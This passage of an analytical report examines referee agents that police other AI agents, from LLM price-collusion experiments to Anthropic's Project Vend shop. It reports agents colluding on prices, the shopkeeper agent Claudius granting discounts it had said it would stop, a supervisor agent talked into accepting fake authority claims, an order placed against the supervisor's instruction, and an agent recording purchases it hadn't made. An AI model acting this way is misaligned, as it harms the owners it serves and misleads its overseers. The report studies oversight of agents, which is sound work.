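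A cartel could also punish a seller on other platforms. Banerjee therefore suggests that platforms adopt the rule together, or that regulators require it where platforms profit from high prices.

### When intervention could make collusion worse

Some proposals for mediating between AI agents aim for the opposite of competition. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator that would influence which AI agents people choose. They use existing data on how 13 models bargain with each other to calculate what would happen if two bargainers each picked the model that served them best.

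According to one calculation, a platform that allowed only certain Gemini models would raise the bargainers' combined gain by about 11%. But if the platform also allowed one older Gemini model, the bargainers could settle on it and do worse than without any restriction. A mediator that recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to bargainers who followed the advice would raise the combined gain by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original gain. Nobody has tested such a mediator with live agents.

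A higher combined gain is good when a buyer and a seller bargain, because fewer worthwhile deals fail. But maximising the combined gain of competing sellers would harm customers. The headphone shops' combined profit is highest at the monopoly price, so a mediator that maximised it would organise a cartel. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a model can include outsiders whom the mediation affects, and a model of pricing agents would have to include the customers.

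*Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?* (Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu, 2026) shows how easily a penalty can target the wrong behavior. Four LLMs repeatedly chose between a cooperative option that supports market stability and an aggressive option that cuts prices. In the final phase, an "antitrust" rule deducted five points for every aggressive choice. The rule therefore punished price cuts, which real antitrust law is meant to encourage.

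| Model | Cooperative choices at the start | Cooperative choices under the "antitrust" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.7% | 15.5% |

Stanomir and colleagues conclude that regulation can disrupt collusion. But three of the four models almost always cut prices at the start, so there was no collusion among them to disrupt, and all three cut prices less often under the rule. The experiment is better evidence that some LLMs respond strongly to a penalty even when it pushes them towards high prices. Because other phases came between the start and the rule, the experiment can't isolate how much of the change the penalty caused.

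### A critic inside one seller

A shop owner can also put a referee between its own agents. In one design for customer service, an agent called SalesMaker writes a persuasive reply, another called BrandDefender criticises any misleading claims in it, and a third called Responder combines the reply and the criticism into the answer the customer receives. The design addresses the worry that an agent rewarded for closing sales will mislead customers.

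If SalesMaker falsely claims that a pair of headphones is waterproof, BrandDefender can object before the customer reads the claim. But BrandDefender only advises, and Responder, which writes the final answer, may keep a milder version of the claim. BrandDefender also looks for dishonesty rather than overly generous discounts, so an honest offer of 60% off could pass without comment. To protect its margins, a shop would need to add the price and cost checks from the late-parcel example and give BrandDefender the power to block a reply.

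The design comes without test results. A useful trial would give the same customer requests to the system with and without BrandDefender, then count false claims, discounts that push the margin below the shop's minimum, and lost sales in each case.

### Incentives against warnings

| Test or proposal | What the referee sees | What it can do | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra, warning | Nothing | Warn in the prompt | Price falls from 1.73 to 1.58 | Seven runs, and prices rise with the other prompt |
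| Garra, damages | Prices, sales, and the competitive and monopoly prices | Deduct money from profits | Price falls from 1.73 to 1.51 | Seven runs, and real regulators don't know the benchmarks |
| Garra, extra seller | Nothing | Compete for customers | Price falls from 1.73 to 1.33 | Changes the market |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, written ban | Nothing | Forbid collusion | Severe collusion falls from 50% to 44% of runs | Average severity rises for two of the six pairs of models |
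| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced rules | Quantities and market shares | Warn, fine and suspend | Severe collusion falls from 50% to 6% of runs | The same measures drive the fines and the score |
| Johnson and colleagues, steering | Current and past prices | Make sellers more or less visible | Low prices with the more complex rules | Simulated with Q-learning, not LLMs |
| Banerjee, price-drop rule | Prices, sales and estimated costs | Compensate a seller for retaliation | Excess price falls from 14.9% to 7.9% | Q-learning only, and assumes stable costs |
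| Madmon and Tennenholtz, mediator | Past results for each pair of models | Restrict or subsidise models | Combined gain rises by 11% or 30% | A calculation, and would help cartels if used among sellers |
| Stanomir and colleagues, "antitrust" rule | Each choice to cut prices or not | Deduct points | Three of four models cut prices less often than at the start | Penalises the wrong choice |
| Three-agent sales design | The draft reply | Criticise it | Unknown | Untested |

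Garra concludes that changing an agent's incentives works better than giving it a written warning, as do Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Their experiments offer some support for this, but Garra's is too small to establish it, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues evaluate agents on the same behaviour that they fine.

The claim is also too broad, because other written text can greatly affect prices. In Garra's runs without a regulator, replacing the profit prompt with the undercutting prompt lowered the average price by 0.33. Damages lowered it by 0.22. Lee and Park's reminder about lower prices reduced profit gains with two firms, though far more for some models than others.

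The warnings may have had weak results because of their content rather than because they were only text. A reminder that lower prices attract customers shows the agent a way to earn more, which is its main goal, whereas heeding a warning about a regulator means giving up profit to avoid a penalty that the agent never sees. A fair test would compare a warning, a reminder about undercutting and a real penalty across several models, with enough runs to distinguish their effects.

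Penalties have an advantage over prompts because they don't require the firm's cooperation. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add a sentence to its agent's prompt that lowers them, and it can delete it after an inspection.

These experiments also make penalties look easier to use than they are. Garra's agents saw the deduction in the same period they set the price, whereas real antitrust fines can take years. An agent that reprices every hour and sees its last 100 periods has only about four days of history, so it could not learn from such a fine by itself. Its owner would have to change its instructions or deduct the expected fine from the profits it sees.

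## A shop in which one AI agent approved another's discounts

Anthropic tried using a referee agent on the owner's behalf in Project Vend, a small shop in its San Francisco office that sold goods for real money.

### A shopkeeper without a manager

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a single agent, Claudius, run the shop for about a month. Claudius used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

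The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The sharpest loss came from a large batch of cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid. Customers also talked Claudius into giving out discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

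Claudius even offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who one employee said made up 99% of its customers. On an item bought for \$2 and listed at \$2.50, the discount would turn a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests.

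### Fewer discounts, more refunds

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it gave Claudius a manager, a CEO agent called Seymour Cash. All financial decisions needed Seymour's approval, and it forbade margins below 50%. Seymour also set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it on Slack. Anthropic hoped Seymour would stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items.

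| Measure | Result after Seymour's arrival |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers | More than 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

Seymour succeeded only as measured by discounts and free items, because customers were getting more of their money back in other ways. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour, its CEO.

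Whether the shop gave away less in total depends on how much each kind of concession cost, and Anthropic reports only how their numbers changed. Suppose the average size of each kind stayed the same. If $D$, $G$, $R$ and $C$ are the weekly costs of discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits before Seymour, the shop saved money only if

$$0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C$$

The published percentages are consistent with either a net saving or a net loss after Seymour's arrival. If the shop had been losing \$100 a week on discounts, \$40 on giveaways, \$20 on refunds and \$20 on credits, the changes would have saved \$100 a week and added \$60 in costs. If refunds had cost \$50 a week instead of \$20, the saving would still have been \$100, but the added costs would have been \$120.

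Some of the increase in refunds may also have been justified. A customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, and a shop that sells more will have more such customers. During this phase Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London.

Seymour's own rules may have made Claudius more likely to give refunds, because their only fixed number was a 50% minimum margin on prices. If the shop buys an item for \$5, sells it for \$10 and later refunds the \$10, the price still meets the rule, although the shop has lost \$5. The refund would have counted towards a limit on the total value of all concessions, like the one in the late-parcel example.

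### How much Seymour's refusals can explain

Seymour approved eight requests for every refusal, or about 89% of them. Whether that was too lenient depends on how many of the requests deserved approval. Finding out would require an independent review of a sample of the requests, and Anthropic doesn't report one.

The approval rate raises doubt about whether Seymour's refusals explain the 80% fall in discounts. Suppose Seymour refused 100 requests and approved 800. If it was equally strict about every kind of concession, it refused only 11% of the discounts Claudius asked for. Refusals could account for the 80% fall only if nearly all of them were of discounts. For example, Claudius might have asked for 125 discounts, of which Seymour refused 100, and for 775 other concessions, all of which Seymour approved.

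Otherwise, most of the fall must have come from Claudius asking for fewer discounts. Seymour deserves some credit if Claudius held back because it needed approval. But Anthropic also says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and that employees had started to tire of pressing for deals. Either change would have reduced requests even without a referee.

### Two agents with the same blind spots

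Anthropic says Seymour performed poorly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and so shared many of its weaknesses and blind spots. In the clearest example, an employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop and the employee settling any difference from the market price later. Neither agent noticed that US law has banned such contracts since 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan only after another employee mentioned the law.

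Tirole's remedy of paying the supervisor for reports wouldn't have helped here, because Seymour saw nothing to report.

The August 2026 study in which Anthropic ran its pricing game has another example of copies acting alike. Of 30 agents that started work on a software project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This makes shared blind spots plausible, but it doesn't measure how often two copies miss the same bad discount. Replacing Seymour with a different company's model and giving it the same requests would test this directly, but Anthropic reports no such test.

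Andon Labs' founders, who built the shop, described a second problem in a June 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space. They said that Seymour was very strict at first. Then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would end up with the same view. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, suspects that both agents remained helpful assistants underneath, even though Seymour had been prompted to put profit first. He also thinks that hours of conversation filled their working memory with each other's messages and crowded out information from outside. Some of these conversations lasted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence".

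A different model might have caught the onion contract, but it could still be swayed by a persuasive story. To prevent that, the referee could decide each request once, from the order records, without negotiating with the requesting agent.

Anthropic's August 2026 study offers some support for the idea that discussion itself can do harm. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew other facts that together pointed to the right one. With most models, groups voted for the right option only 17 to 36% of the time after discussion, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose it. Groups using the strongest model, Mythos 5, were right about 85% of the time, so better models may reduce the problem. However, the agents in this test were equals, and none had a customer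 to please.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders test the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which the newspaper's journalists tried hard to get things for free. Claudius started with a balance of \$1,000.

The first version had no Seymour and used the older model, Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, it gave away almost all its stock within days and ended up more than \$1,000 in the red.

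About a week into the trial, a second version took over, running on the newer Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour in charge. For a while, Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist made false claims about Seymour's authority. The agents eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

Claudius warned Seymour that the claims looked fabricated, and Seymour asked for confirmation from people it could trust. They gave in only after talking it over, so shared blind spots don't explain this failure well. Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius may have gone wrong because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. That fits Petersson's account of long conversations. A program that let only the owner change Seymour's powers would have prevented the agents from changing them, however long they talked.

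Most customers don't try this hard to cheat a shop. But a single success was enough to make everything free for everyone, and a shop open to the public can't keep such customers out.

The trial can't show how much difference Seymour made, because the second version also had a better model and the journalists had a week of practice by then.

### Procedures, cost data and separate roles

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow set procedures was among the changes that helped the most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item in the inventory system, and a new tool let it collect payment before placing an order.

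These changes take effect before a referee would, because an agent that can see that a cube cost \$50 is less likely to offer it for \$40.

Anthropic also thinks separating roles helped. A new agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom merchandise so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius's stress balls were the shop's best-selling product and had a profit margin of over 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

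The shop's own-brand hats, however, sold at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why. If the shop sold them while Seymour's minimum margin was in force, nothing enforced the rule. Seymour also made an arithmetic mistake in the message that set out the rule. The message gave a revenue target of \$15,000 and revenue so far of \$2,649.20, which leaves \$12,350.80 to earn, but Seymour wrote \$12,287.25. A few lines of code could have done the subtraction correctly and rejected the hats' price at the checkout.

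Anthropic's ranking of what helped is a judgment by the people who ran the shop, not the result of a controlled comparison. They changed the model twice, added tools, rewrote instructions and opened new locations, and they say there was no clean break between the phases. They could have run the shop in one city with Seymour and in another without, but Anthropic describes no such comparison.

The timing of the shop's profits doesn't show what caused them. The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Seymour's revenue target was for the third quarter, so it was probably in charge before the steady profits began. Those profits could have come from Seymour, the procedures, a better model or customers who had stopped asking for deals.

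If customers had lost interest, Seymour's effect on discounts would look larger than it was. Rising sales would make the effect look smaller, because more sales normally bring more discounts as well as more refunds.

### A chief agent in a software task

Anthropic's August 2026 study also tested whether a chief helps a group of agents, this time in software development. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. One version of the prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together. Another told them which kinds of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. The last made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

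The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a speed that didn't suit human players.

This is only weak support for the view that Seymour didn't help. The chief in this task handed out work and had no money to protect or discounts to refuse. When every game is that bad, even a useful chief might not improve the result noticeably. Anthropic's coordination charts also average the three prompts together, so a difference might not show.

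In the software task, assigning roles made as little difference as appointing a chief, although Anthropic believes that separate roles helped the shop. If the task is evidence against approving agents, it is also evidence against separate roles.

### Later shops

Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that by June 2026 Seymour and Claudius were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work better. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, which left less for a strict manager to do. If this account is right, two agents can improve even when both run on the same model.

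The founders also described a purchase that Seymour had told Claudius not to make. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until after it had placed the order. Seymour could send instructions but couldn't block the payment, and a referee in that position can fail even when its judgment is right.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company runs shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Petersson said he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better. But in a test with about 25 Fortune journalists, another of the company's agents lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. To check a refund, a referee would have needed records other than that agent's notes.

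According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its staff could read nearly every customer conversation, but not all of the vending agents' reasoning and messages to each other. The company therefore also uses AI agents to oversee the vending agents.

Neither the interview nor Lichtenberg's article gives the number of discounts, refunds or credits a lead agent approved or refused, so readers can't tell from them whether newer models make better referees. Anthropic's percentages from 2025 remain the most useful figures on this shop. When the interviewers asked when a group of agents needs a CEO, one of the founders said Andon Labs had explored the question "almost" too little.
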